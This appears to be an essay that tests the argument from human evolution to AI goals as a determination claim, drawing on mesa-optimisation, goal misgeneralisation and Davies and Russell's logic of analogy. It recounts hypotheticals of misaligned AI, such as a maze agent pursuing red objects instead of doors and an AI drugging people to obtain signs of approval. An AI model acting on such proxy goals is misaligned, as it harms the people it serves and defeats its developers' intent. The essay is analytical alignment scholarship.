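# Does Human Evolution Predict the Goals of Trained AI? The Analogy Tested as a Determination Claim

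## The argument from human evolution to AI goals

The argument from human evolution is an AI safety argument about what advanced AI systems will want. Natural selection built the human brain by favouring whatever spread an organism's genes, yet few people aim to spread their genes, and many use contraception. Developers build AI systems through a superficially similar process, repeatedly adjusting a system so that it scores better on some measure. Proponents infer that an AI built this way will also end up wanting something other than a high score on that measure.

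The argument's best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Critics reply that evolution differs too much from AI training to reveal anything about it. The dispute depends on how the two processes work.

### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

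Natural selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in a passage that Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* (2014) reproduces. The members of a species must vary, the variation must be partly heritable (offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble strangers), and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose half of a population carries a variant and leaves 2.2 surviving offspring each on average, the other half leaves 2.0, and all offspring inherit their parent's type. The variant's share then rises, without anyone having to intend it, from 50% to about 52% in one generation and to about 72% in ten.

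Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's contribution to spreading its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. Biologists weight the effect on a relative by relatedness, which is one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. An animal that gives up one offspring and thereby lets its full sister raise three more increases its inclusive fitness by ½ (−1 + ½ × 3 = ½), so selection can favour a tendency to make such sacrifices. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, counts the concept among the shared foundations of evolutionary explanations for otherwise puzzling social behaviour.

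### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, a developer chooses a loss function, written J, which measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. For each parameter it computes the slope of the loss, meaning the rate at which J would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and it moves the parameter a little way in the opposite direction. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the procedure to a ball that rolls a short way downhill in the dark, stops, and rolls again. The update rule is

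θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

where θᵢ is any one of the parameters and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A network with a single parameter can illustrate one step of gradient descent. Suppose its output is θ times its input, and the training data is one example with input 2 and desired output 6. The loss is J = ½(6 − 2θ)². If θ starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is ½ × 4² = 8, and the slope is −2 × (6 − 2) = −8. With ε = 0.1, the step moves θ from 1 to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 2.88. Further steps bring θ towards 3, where the loss is zero.

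Training a large model applies the same rule to billions of parameters at once. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives a numerical reward, the updates raise expected reward instead of lowering a loss. In both cases, the update depends only on how the loss or expected reward changes with each parameter. It does not specify what, if anything, the network should aim at, just as natural selection does not specify what organisms should aim at.

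### Outer objectives and learned motivations

Natural selection and gradient descent are both selection processes, meaning procedures that change a system according to how well it scores. The outer objective is the quantity by which such a process favours some variants or changes over others. The learned motivation is what the finished system pursues for its own sake. The two can differ unnoticed as long as pursuing the learned motivation also serves the outer objective. A distribution shift, a change between the situations that shaped a system and those it later meets, can expose the difference.

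The human taste for sweet food is a simple case. The outer objective was inclusive genetic fitness. When food was scarce, people who enjoyed sweetness got more nutrition, so selection favored a liking for sweet things, which was the learned motivation. This liking served fitness well enough until the shift, when people learned to produce sugar cheaply. The liking has persisted, and it now makes many people overweight.

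Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give an AI example in which a program learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A program that aims for doors would earn exactly the same reward as one that aims for red things, so the reward does not distinguish between them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the program may go to a door or, just as skilfully, to a red object. In the second case, its ability to navigate has carried over to the new maze but the intended aim has not.

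### The argument in steps

Writers on the subject phrase the argument in many ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness as such.
3. AI training is also optimisation of a system by an outer objective.
4. So a trained AI will not pursue its training objective as such.

The words "as such" matter because a parent who loves a child usually helps spread the parent's genes without aiming to. Likewise, an AI could do everything its training rewarded while pursuing a different goal.

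Critics have disputed the premises about humans as well as the comparison with AI. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that the usual account of the human case is misleading and that, to the extent the analogy holds, AIs should be more likely to do what training selected for. We will accept steps 1 and 2 for now.

The conclusion is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it doesn't establish what the AI will pursue instead of its training objective or whether that would be harmful. To get from step 4 to catastrophe, one must add claims about how strange the learned motivations will be and how much power the system will have to act on them.

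### From 2007 to 2026

Yudkowsky worked out the human half of the argument in blog posts in 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* argued that organisms carry out the behaviours that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those behaviours still help. *Thou Art Godshatter* asked why evolution gave humans any motivation except inclusive genetic fitness, since a creature that wanted only that would seem better designed. After menopause, for example, such a woman would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family's resources, and then kill herself. Yudkowsky answered that selection had no way to install a desire for fitness, because no brain had represented the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and that it instead built up many separate desires that had each gone along with fitness in the past.

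Hubinger and colleagues introduced the standard terms for the AI side of the analogy. The problem had been discussed under the name "optimization daemons", which came out of conversations about humans and evolution, and they wanted a term with fewer human connotations. They use "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter settings. It may also find a network that itself searches, for instance by planning. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they take to mean "below". The base objective is what this account calls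 the outer objective, and the mesa-objective is the learned motivation of a system that plans. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the search found that performed well in training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls closing the gap between those two objectives the inner alignment problem. (The outer alignment problem is closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.) The paper uses evolution as an illustration. Most organisms, including plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has fixed in advance, whereas human brains search for ways to reach goals, and those goals make no mention of how common a person's genes are in the population. A footnote cautions that the comparison is not expected to survive intense scrutiny. It is offered as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence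 proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often.

Yudkowsky went much further three years later in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to end in disaster. He wrote that optimising hard on an exact, simple loss function does not produce a mind that aims at that function, and that this is what happened in the only known case. He also said he would expect the pattern in "outer optimization loops on the order of both 'natural selection' and 'gradient descent'", a passage Steven Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Yudkowsky was now treating the human case as an instance of a general regularity rather than only an illustration. Also in 2022, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* used the human case as the "central analogy" for a further prediction, that an AI's abilities will extend to new domains and its alignment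 will not.

The fullest popular statement of the argument is chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), titled "You Don't Get What You Train For" (*Resources for Chapter 4*, online supplement). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the chapter's case rests on how indirectly selection shapes behaviour. Selection favoured individuals who enjoyed the taste of sugar, rather than creating a desire for energy-rich food. Once their descendants controlled their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which has the taste without the energy. Developers likewise cannot directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they reward outward signs of help, such as expressed approval. An AI with more control over its surroundings than it had in training might obtain those signs by drugging people, or might turn out to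 have a stranger preference, as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people were pursuing and what the environment rewarded became a large one after a "technological upgrade", with Oreos and Doritos as the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers will almost certainly fail to give an AI drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training. One critical response, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, treats the evolutionary comparison as their book's main argument against alignment methods based on gradient descent. On that reading, much of their case against these methods depends on whether the comparison holds.

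The example has become ordinary teaching material. In lecture notes for undergraduates, Hanada explains inner alignment with "a famous example", humans, and cites contraception and the taste for sweets. Hanada concludes only that there is no guarantee a network's own objective will match the loss function, since the two need to agree only on the training data. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an existence proof. It is much weaker than the "almost certainly" claim, which rests on the same human example.

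### What step 3 takes for granted

Step 3 is that people and trained AI systems both result from a process that adjusts a system according to a score. Step 4 follows only if this similarity determines whether the system ends up pursuing the score. Someone can accept all three premises and still believe that human motivations turned out as they did for another reason that has no counterpart in AI.

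Yudkowsky's 2007 explanation is that humans lack a desire for fitness because ancestral brains had no concept of fitness for selection to work with. If this is right, the explanation does not obviously apply to a language model, whose training text includes descriptions of how developers train language models. Soares replies that people now understand fitness and still have not begun to eat or have sex for its sake. But this reply depends on a new claim about when motivations change, which does not follow from the similarity in step 3.

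Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) illustrates the gap in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI. The pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ but says that the differences are not relevant to the morals he draws. This is the missing premise, and he gives no reason for it. The optimist mentions a network trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face). Researchers examined its internal workings and found that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition, which was the purpose of the training. The pessimist replies that such success is a fact about a particular optimiser, training set and test. He is right, but the same is true of humans, whom one optimiser shaped in one ancestral environment and who then met one modern world. In a comment under Soares's post, a reader draws the practical consequence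 that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, so pointing to humans cannot separate the proposals that do this well from those that do not.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat some differences between evolution and gradient descent as decisive. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's supplement, they describe both as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour. But they argue that the two are otherwise so unlike that nobody should expect gradient descent to produce friendship or honesty as evolution did, and they advise care with biological analogies. These positions are consistent, because an AI might fail to pursue its outer objective, as humans do, without sharing any of their kindness. But holding both positions requires an account of which features of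 the human case depend on the presence of an outer objective and which depend on the particular optimisation process.

Another page of the supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, contains an example that shows why. Someone who knew only biological arms might reason that evolution optimised arms for grasping and lifting, that those arms are full of blood, and that robot arms will be full of blood too, since engineers optimise them for the same tasks. The premises are true but the conclusion is false, because the presence of blood depends on which structures are easy for evolution to build. The same reasoning would be right about joints, because any rigid arm that has to bend needs them. The argument from human evolution assumes that the gap between learned motivation and outer objective is like the joints.

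## Determination rules: when one case can support a conclusion about another

*A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) uses an example about used cars to show when a fact about one case supports a conclusion about another. Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback. John's car is worth about $3,500, so Bob's is very probably worth about the same. John's car is also red, but that is no reason to conclude that Bob's is red.

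The two inferences have the same shape. The known case is the source, S, and the case to be predicted is the target, T. They share a property P (here, being a car of that model and year), the source has a further property Q, and the conclusion is that the target has Q as well:

P(S) and Q(S)  
P(T)  
Therefore Q(T)

Both inferences have true premises, but only one is good. The difference must lie in something the premises leave out. Davies and Russell, who worked on artificial intelligence, wanted a program that would draw analogies only when it should, so they needed to know exactly what was missing.

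### Justification and non-redundancy

Part of the task is to solve what they call the justification problem, which is to find background knowledge that, added to the premises, guarantees the conclusion. Counting similarities doesn't solve it. Suppose someone examines a red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak is scratched. The next red robin will probably also have longer legs than beak, but probably won't have the scratch, although the similarity between the two birds is the same for both inferences. Counting instances doesn't help either, because each generalisation has one supporting instance and no known counterexample.

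One could add the premise that every car of this model, year and condition is worth about $3,500. This makes the conclusion certain, but it makes John's car irrelevant, since Bob could work out his car's value from the new premise alone. Davies and Russell call this the non-redundancy problem. To avoid it, the background knowledge must settle the question when combined with the source, but not on its own.

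### The two forms of the rule

Their solution is the determination rule, a statement that any two cases alike in one respect are alike in another. Bob may not know what his car is worth, but he can still know that make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine a car's value. If John's car matches his in these respects, Bob can infer the value of his own car from the price of John's. He knows no such rule about colour. The features that determine the value are called the determinant, and the value is called the resultant.

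In its functional form, the rule is

for all x and y, F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y)

where F(x) is the value of the determinant for x (the full description of a car, say), G(x) is the value of the resultant (its price), and the arrow means "implies". In words, any two things with the same F have the same G. The rule doesn't specify which price goes with which description, and for that one has to look at a source.

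When the question has a yes-or-no answer, the rule can take a simpler form:

(for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) or (for all x, P(x) ⇒ not Q(x))

The rule is that either all Ps are Q or none are. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies 1988) gives the example of believing that either all cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge have to pay a toll or none do. Someone who believes this needs to watch only one car to learn whether they all do.

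A determination rule can favour a source that is less similar to the target. Davies and Russell imagine a program that must infer Jack's native language. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. The program has records of Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a shorter British woman. Giuseppe has more in common with Jack, but a program with the rule that nationality determines native language uses Jill's record and answers "English".

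### Uniformity and relevance

Even that rule has exceptions, such as Switzerland, India and Canada. Davies therefore defined a statistical counterpart of determination called uniformity, which measures how often cases alike in F are alike in G. For each value of F, one takes pairs of cases with that value and finds the share of pairs that also agree in G. Uniformity is the average of these shares:

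U(G | F) = (1/p) Σᵢ wᵢ · Pr(G(x) = G(y) | F(x) = F(y) = vᵢ)

Here v₁ to vₚ are the p observed values of F, and the weights wᵢ account for differences in sample quality. If sample quality is unknown, every weight is 1.

The following table, with invented figures, lists eight cars of three models.

| Model | Prices | Pairs with equal prices | Colours | Pairs with the same colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
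| A | $3,500, $3,500 | 1 of 1 | red, blue | 0 of 1 |
| B | $5,000, $5,000 | 1 of 1 | red, red | 1 of 1 |
| C | $2,000, $2,000, $3,000, $3,000 | 2 of 6 | red, red, blue, blue | 2 of 6 |

The uniformity of price given model is (1 + 1 + ⅓) / 3, or about 0.78. For colour it is (0 + 1 + ⅓) / 3, or about 0.44.

Pooling all eight same-model pairs would give a lower figure for price, 4 out of 8, because model C supplies six of the pairs. Davies illustrates the choice between these methods with a traveller on a desert island who meets a green bird of an unfamiliar species, a "shreeble", and wonders whether the next shreeble will be green. Nine of the ten species the traveller knows are nearly uniform in colour, but the tenth varies widely and is far more numerous. Because the traveller is asking about a new species, each known species should count once, however many birds belong to it. Pooling would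 be right for someone drawing another pair at random from the birds already known.

High uniformity doesn't show that F is informative, since G might hardly vary. In Davies's example, the colour of one man's shirt determines how many steps the Statue of Liberty has, because the number of steps never changes. Davies therefore defines statistical relevance as the uniformity of G given F minus the probability that two cases agree in G regardless of F. In the table, 4 of the 28 pairs of cars have equal prices (0.14), so the relevance of model to price is 0.78 − 0.14, or about 0.63 using unrounded values. For colour, 13 of the 28 pairs agree (0.46), and the relevance of model to colour is only about 0.02.

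Davies also defines relevance logically. A fact is relevant to G if it belongs to some set of facts that determines G and that would no longer determine G without it. The last condition is needed because a set that determines G still does so when unnecessary facts are added. For example, a person's postcode determines which state they live in, and so does their postcode together with how pleasant their neighbours are.

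### The evolution argument in this form

We can now write out the argument from human evolution in full. Let P(x) be "a selection process strongly optimised x for an outer objective", and let Q(x) be "x pursues that objective as such". Humans are the source, and an AI trained by gradient descent is the target. The argument supplies P(S), not-Q(S) and P(T), and concludes not-Q(T). The missing premise is a determination rule:

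*Either every system that a selection process has strongly optimised pursues its outer objective as such, or none does.*

The human case rules out the first possibility, which leaves the second, and the conclusion about AI follows. If the rule is true, the single case of humans is enough, just as Bob needs to ask only one other owner to price his car. But if no rule of this kind holds even approximately, finding more similarities between evolution and AI training will not make the argument work.

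An inference from one case can go wrong in three ways, so there are three tests for it to pass.

1. Match: the source and the target have the same value of the determinant. A 1975 Mustang fails this test as a guide to the price of a 1982 one.
2. Constancy: all cases with that value of the determinant have the same resultant. The inference about colour fails here, because cars of one model come in several colours.
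3. Non-redundancy: the source tells us something that background knowledge about the target did not already imply. John's car fails this test if Bob owns a price guide.

Match is easier to defend than it may seem. Any two cases differ in countless ways, and most of the differences may be irrelevant, so a list of differences between natural selection and gradient descent, which critics of the evolution argument often give, is not enough to refute it. A resultant can have more than one determinant. Davies notes that a person's postcode determines their state, and so does the name of their state capital, so two people with different postcodes may still match on the capital. A defender of the argument needs only one determinant on which humans and AI agree. To defeat the argument at this point, a critic has to show that each proposed determinant either leaves out something relevant or includes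 something on which humans and AI differ.

Constancy is harder to establish. One strongly optimised system that pursued its outer objective as such would refute the strict rule, but would only lower the uniformity of a statistical one. Humans alone cannot provide evidence of constancy, because uniformity is a share of pairs of cases and one case makes no pairs. If humans are the only known case, as Yudkowsky holds, uniformity cannot be measured, and support for the rule has to come from theory or from other kinds of system.

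The non-redundancy test creates a difficulty for the argument's most confident supporters. Suppose someone has independent grounds, perhaps Hubinger and colleagues' example of the maze program, for thinking that optimisation hardly ever produces a system that aims at its outer objective. The conclusion about AI then follows without the human case, which only illustrates it. If the human case is the only ground, it isn't redundant, but then nothing supports the rule needed to extend the conclusion to AI. The human case is most useful when someone has reason to believe that a shared feature settles the outcome but doesn't know which outcome it produces. Direct study of trained AI systems leaves less for the human case to add, much as a price guide would in the example of Bob.

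### Weitzenfeld and the near match

The idea that an analogy can be a valid deduction is slightly older than the car example. Weitzenfeld's *Valid Reasoning by Analogy* (1984) proposed that reasoning by analogy is deductive and starts from a premise, often uncertain, that two structures are isomorphic, meaning that their parts can be paired in a way that preserves the relations between them. Davies and Russell credit Weitzenfeld with recognising that such reasoning can be valid, and credit Davies's 1985 undergraduate thesis with a form of the premise that also solves the non-redundancy problem.

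Waters (1986), in *Taking Analogical Inference Seriously*, explains isomorphism with Weitzenfeld's example of two games. In the game of 15, two players take turns picking up cards numbered from one to nine, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a grid with the rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three cards do. Picking a card is therefore the same as marking a square in noughts and crosses, and anyone who knows which sets of marks win noughts and crosses can deduce which sets of cards win the game of 15.

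In Weitzenfeld's more practical example, an estate agent prices a house by finding a similar one that sold recently. The agent may understand little about how the market sets prices, and needs only to assume that it sets both prices in the same way. Usually no recent sale matches the house exactly, so the agent takes the closest one and adjusts its price for each difference, such as an extra bedroom. Weitzenfeld calls the adjusted house a "virtual analogue". Each adjustment can introduce error.

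Waters finds the same method in Charles Darwin's argument from artificial selection, the breeding of domestic plants and animals, to natural selection. Darwin admitted that the laws of variation and inheritance were largely unknown. But whatever they were, they worked the same way on farms and in the wild, so breeders' results showed that selection could add up small variations into large changes. The two cases differed in who or what did the selecting. To adjust for this, Darwin imagined, in an unpublished sketch of 1842, a being "infinitely more sagacious than man" selecting for thousands of years, and asked what it could not achieve.

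An argument from humans to AI could also take this form, starting with human motivations and adjusting them for each relevant difference between evolution and AI training. Darwin could leave the mechanisms of variation and inheritance unexplained because both of his cases shared them. But natural selection and gradient descent turn scores into changes by different mechanisms, so the argument would have to adjust for that difference, which would require knowing how the mechanism affects motivation.

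### The abstraction trade-off

Two cases that differ in detail can still match when described more abstractly. A 1982 Mustang and a 1983 Mustang differ in year, but both are Mustangs from the early 1980s. Natural selection and gradient descent likewise differ in nearly every detail, but both are selection processes or, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe them, optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters.

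A more abstract description makes match easier to satisfy but constancy harder. Suppose description A is more abstract than description B, so that any two cases alike in B are also alike in A, but not always the reverse. Every pair that matches under B then matches under A, and some further pairs match only under A. If A determines the resultant, so does B, because two cases alike in B are alike in A and hence alike in the resultant. But B may determine the resultant when A does not. A description so detailed that it fits only one case has perfect constancy but never matches that case to another. If the description is just "a thing", every object matches every other, and constancy would require all things to be alike in the resultant.

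The table of cars shows this. Suppose the two cheaper cars of model C are in poor condition and the other six cars are in good condition. If the determinant is model and condition together, cars that match always have the same price, so uniformity rises from 0.78 to 1. But the number of matching pairs falls from eight to four.

For the evolution argument, the choice of description looks roughly like this:

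| Proposed determinant | Do humans and trained AI match? | Other cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection acting on genes | No | All other organisms |
| Blind adjustment of inner parameters according to a score | Yes | All other organisms and all trained networks, however small |
| Any process that shapes a thing to do a job well | Yes | Robot arms, bottle caps, programs that people write by hand |

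The broadest description is too broad because it includes programs whose goals were written in directly. A programmer can write the goal of checkmate into a chess program's search, and that program does pursue the objective that shaped it. The argument needs the middle description, but that also covers some apparent counterexamples, such as the network that learned an algorithm for modular addition, at least if carrying out the intended computation counts as pursuing the objective. A defender can exclude such cases by narrowing the determinant, for instance to processes that produce general intelligence. But each new condition is another respect in which humans and AI must match, and a condition added only to remove a counterexample has no independent support.

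Davies and Russell met the same difficulty in computer programs that make plans. An exact specification of a problem determines its solution, but this rule is of little use because exactly the same problem rarely occurs twice. They thought the key was to find more abstract descriptions of problems and solutions that still determined one another.

The choice of description also affects whether anyone could learn that the rule is true. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, point out that evidence can't support the "all or none" form as such. Someone who examines many Ps and finds them all Q comes to believe that all Ps are Q, which makes the source redundant. Evidence can support the functional form, as they show with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone opens many bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each holds marbles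 of a single colour, though the colour varies from bag to bag. This supports the rule that the bag determines the colour, so one red marble from a new bag is good evidence that the rest of that bag is red.

In the evolution argument, the bags would be types of selection process and the marbles would be the systems they produce. To learn the rule that each type is uniform, researchers would need several types, each with several products that agree on whether they pursue their outer objective. If the types are narrow, there may be enough of them to learn from, but humans and AI systems come from different types. If all selection processes count as one type, humans and AI systems both come from it, but there are no other types from which to learn the rule.

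### Objections to the account

Philosophers of analogy have objected that determination rules replace one problem of justification with another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha accepts that an analogy becomes a valid deduction once the rule is in place. But he argues that stating and supporting the rule is at least as hard as justifying the analogy, and that scientists often reason well without such a rule. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and it turned out to be an effective painkiller. He did not know every factor that determines such a drug's effects, and researchers who test drugs on animals today don't either.

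Davies replies that the account concerns "what has to be true of the world" for an analogy to be reliable, whatever method someone used to reach it, and was never meant to describe how people reason. Schaumann did not need to know a rule to make a guess, but if nothing that meperidine shared with morphine had any bearing on pain relief, his success was luck. Walliser and colleagues similarly answer Bartha that an uncertain rule still sets the standard for the argument, because confidence in the conclusion should depend on confidence in the rule. When people have no idea how likely the rule is, as with the inference from life on Earth to life on Mars, the analogy only suggests something to investigate. An absurd rule makes the analogy absurd, as when someone infers that a tiger is kind because it has a tail and so does a kind cat.

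Walliser and colleagues go slightly too far when they set the probability of the conclusion equal to that of the rule. The conclusion might be true even if the rule is false, so the probability of the rule is a lower limit (the calculation for the human case is in a later section). Their main point still holds, so someone who is nearly certain about AI because of what happened to humans should be nearly certain of a rule that connects the two.

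The philosopher John Norton raises a more radical objection. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that no general schema separates good analogies from bad ones. Simple schemas allow too many bad analogies. Dark areas on the moon resemble seas but hold no water, and light travels in waves as sound does but needs no medium. Philosophers have responded with increasingly elaborate schemas, but in Norton's view these will always leave gaps that only judgement can fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme example of an inference that would be allowed if only form mattered. Being the same colour has the same logical properties among swans as being congruent has among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

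Norton holds that a good analogy rests on a particular fact about the two cases, which he calls the "fact of analogy". Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, watched them grow and join it, and concluded that they were mountain peaks catching the sun. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on the moon, as they do on Earth. The existence of the mountains follows from this fact by geometry, so the only risk is in accepting the fact. The Earth itself matters little, because Galileo could have compared the moon to any uneven body turning in light from one side.

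This view is close to that of Davies and Russell, who don't claim that an argument's form makes it good. Their inferences about a car's price and its colour have the same form, but a fact about cars makes only the first one good. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, observes that a fact of analogy can itself be a determination rule and uses the price of a used car as an example. Norton mainly adds a point about method, which he illustrates with the Reynolds analogy in engineering. A fluid flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls by friction and also exchanges heat with them. According to the analogy, the two processes vary together, so engineers can calculate the heat transfer from the friction, which is easier to measure. Engineers tested the analogy by measuring both quantities, not by weighing similarities against differences, and found that it holds roughly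 for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow. A determination claim about selection processes needs the same kind of test.

One of Bartha's objections applies both to Norton and to Davies and Russell. In many good analogies, people hope to discover the general fact rather than reason from it. The three medians of a triangle (the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side) meet at a point, which makes it plausible that the four medians of a tetrahedron do too, even to someone who has no theorem covering both. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that tuning forks and glowing hydrogen both produce sets of separate frequencies, so they looked for whole-number ratios between hydrogen's frequencies, like those found in sound. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, and the idea eventually failed, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable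 to try.

An analogy can make a hypothesis worth testing before anyone has found a determinant. Hubinger and colleagues used the human case for little more than this. To the extent that Yudkowsky and Soares base their near-certainty on human evolution, they need a determinant that humans and AI share and that allows very few exceptions.

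## The property to be predicted, and whether humans have it

The determination rule for the evolution argument has so far had one resultant, which is whether a system pursues its outer objective as such. But writers on both sides also use the human case to predict other things, often without noticing the change. Three resultants need separating:

The property to be predicted could be any of three: (a) content, meaning which goals the system ends up with; (b) pursuit, meaning whether it pursues the outer objective as such; or (c) performance, meaning whether its behaviour still scores well on the outer objective after a distribution shift.

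Performance at spreading genes and pursuit of that goal can vary independently. A couple who love children and never think about genes may raise six of them, while someone who cares only about spreading their genes may be infertile. Each resultant therefore needs its own determination rule, and evidence for one rule may be no evidence for another.

Failure to pursue the training objective is harmful only in combination with some fact about content or performance. If an AI had no interest in a well-chosen training objective but still did everything the objective rewarded, its developers would have little reason to object.

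### The three resultants in other species

Natural selection shaped every species for the same outer objective, so studying other animals can give us pairs of cases to compare, which humans alone cannot provide.

The content of animals' goals varies enormously between species. Cats are indifferent to sugar because they cannot taste sweetness. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest and leaves, while a pair of wandering albatrosses feed a single chick for most of a year. Predicting the albatross's attitude to its young from the cuckoo's would give the wrong answer, although the same process shaped both birds for the same objective. Selection for fitness therefore doesn't determine content. Selection combined with a species' diet, habitat and ancestry might, but AI systems don't match any animal on that combination.

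Some goals do recur among animals. An evolutionary psychology comment under Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) lists food, mates, territories, offspring and kin as things that animals track because they correlate with fitness. The comment compares this to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources. If AI systems also come to seek resources, it will be because resources are useful for most purposes, and the animal cases add little to that explanation.

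Performance varies too, as three species show whose surroundings people have changed.

| Species | One thing it is drawn to | Does it pursue fitness as such? | Performance in the changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea turtle (hatchlings) | The brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea | No | Poor on lit coasts, where many crawl inland and die |
| Brown rat | Almost any food | No | Good, since cities are full of food |
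| Cattle | Grazing in a herd | No | Very good by numbers, because people breed them for food |

None of these animals changed its goals to suit the new conditions. The things people built happened to harm the turtles and help the rats. Performance after a distribution shift depends on the particular shift, so a rule based only on the selection process and the objective fails constancy here as well.

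Pursuit is the only outcome that is the same for all the animals. Before the 1980s, researchers often modelled animals as if they were maximising inclusive genetic fitness. According to the comment under Soares's post, this worked well as an approximation in studies of foraging and mating. Few of these researchers thought that an animal's brain contained such a goal. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who pioneered evolutionary psychology, explicitly rejected the model in favour of many specialised adaptations, each dealing with one aspect of fitness.

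Every pair of animal species therefore matches on whether they pursue fitness, so the uniformity is 1. This gives almost no support to the rule the argument needs, because a turtle cannot represent fitness and so could not pursue it whatever process had produced it. Turtles don't want to prove theorems either, but nobody concludes from this that natural selection produces creatures with an aversion to mathematics. Davies's measure of relevance is zero here, as it is for the man's shirt and the steps of the Statue of Liberty.

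Systems are informative cases only if they can represent their outer objective and so could have pursued it. The only products of natural selection that qualify are recent humans, since *Thou Art Godshatter* dates the first explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness to the 20th century. (Whether this late arrival explains the human outcome depends on how selection acts on brains, which is discussed later.) Billions of people could now learn the concept, but they inherited their basic drives from the same ancestors, so they are more like copies of one trained network than the results of many independent training runs.

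### Do people pursue fitness as such?

Soares defends the answer "no" with a series of imaginary offers. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a module that better serves the same functions, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that being blind to beauty will make you attract fewer mates, they will make you just enough more attractive to compensate. In another, your children are about to move from biological bodies to silicon ones and will no longer have genomes. In the last, someone will kill you and use your atoms to build an entity that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can.

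A creature that pursued inclusive genetic fitness would accept the new module, see the loss of its children's genomes as losing almost everything, and consider being killed and replaced one of the best offers it had ever received. Soares expects most readers to react quite differently, and to notice that their objections have nothing to do with how many descendants they will leave.

Byrnes offers sperm donation as a real-world test of whether men explicitly want to maximise their fitness. A donor can have many genetic children without the expense of raising them. If men explicitly wanted to maximise their fitness, they would bid their life savings to donate, but in the United States sperm banks pay the donors.

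The silicon children are the weakest of these examples. Selection favours heritable traits, and DNA matters only because organisms currently inherit traits through it. Human red blood cells discard their DNA as they mature, and ten spare copies of the genome in a cell would not make the organism fitter. If the silicon children resembled their parents and had children who resembled them, one could argue that the family line was still doing what selection favours. The sperm bank example doesn't have this problem, because the donor's children would inherit his traits through DNA.

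Soares also mentions the counterargument that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have made any such change already. This may well have been true in the ancestral environment. But it would show only that human motives performed well there, and motives can perform very well without including the outer objective.

Some people may be exceptions. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) claims that some humans quite obviously optimise for fitness consciously, and suggests that something similar drove the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines and legacies. One clear example would refute a strict rule that no product of natural selection pursues fitness as such, but not a statistical rule that most don't. The nobility is a doubtful example, because wanting an heir to carry on the family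 name is different from valuing a sibling's child half as much as one's own, as maximising fitness would require.

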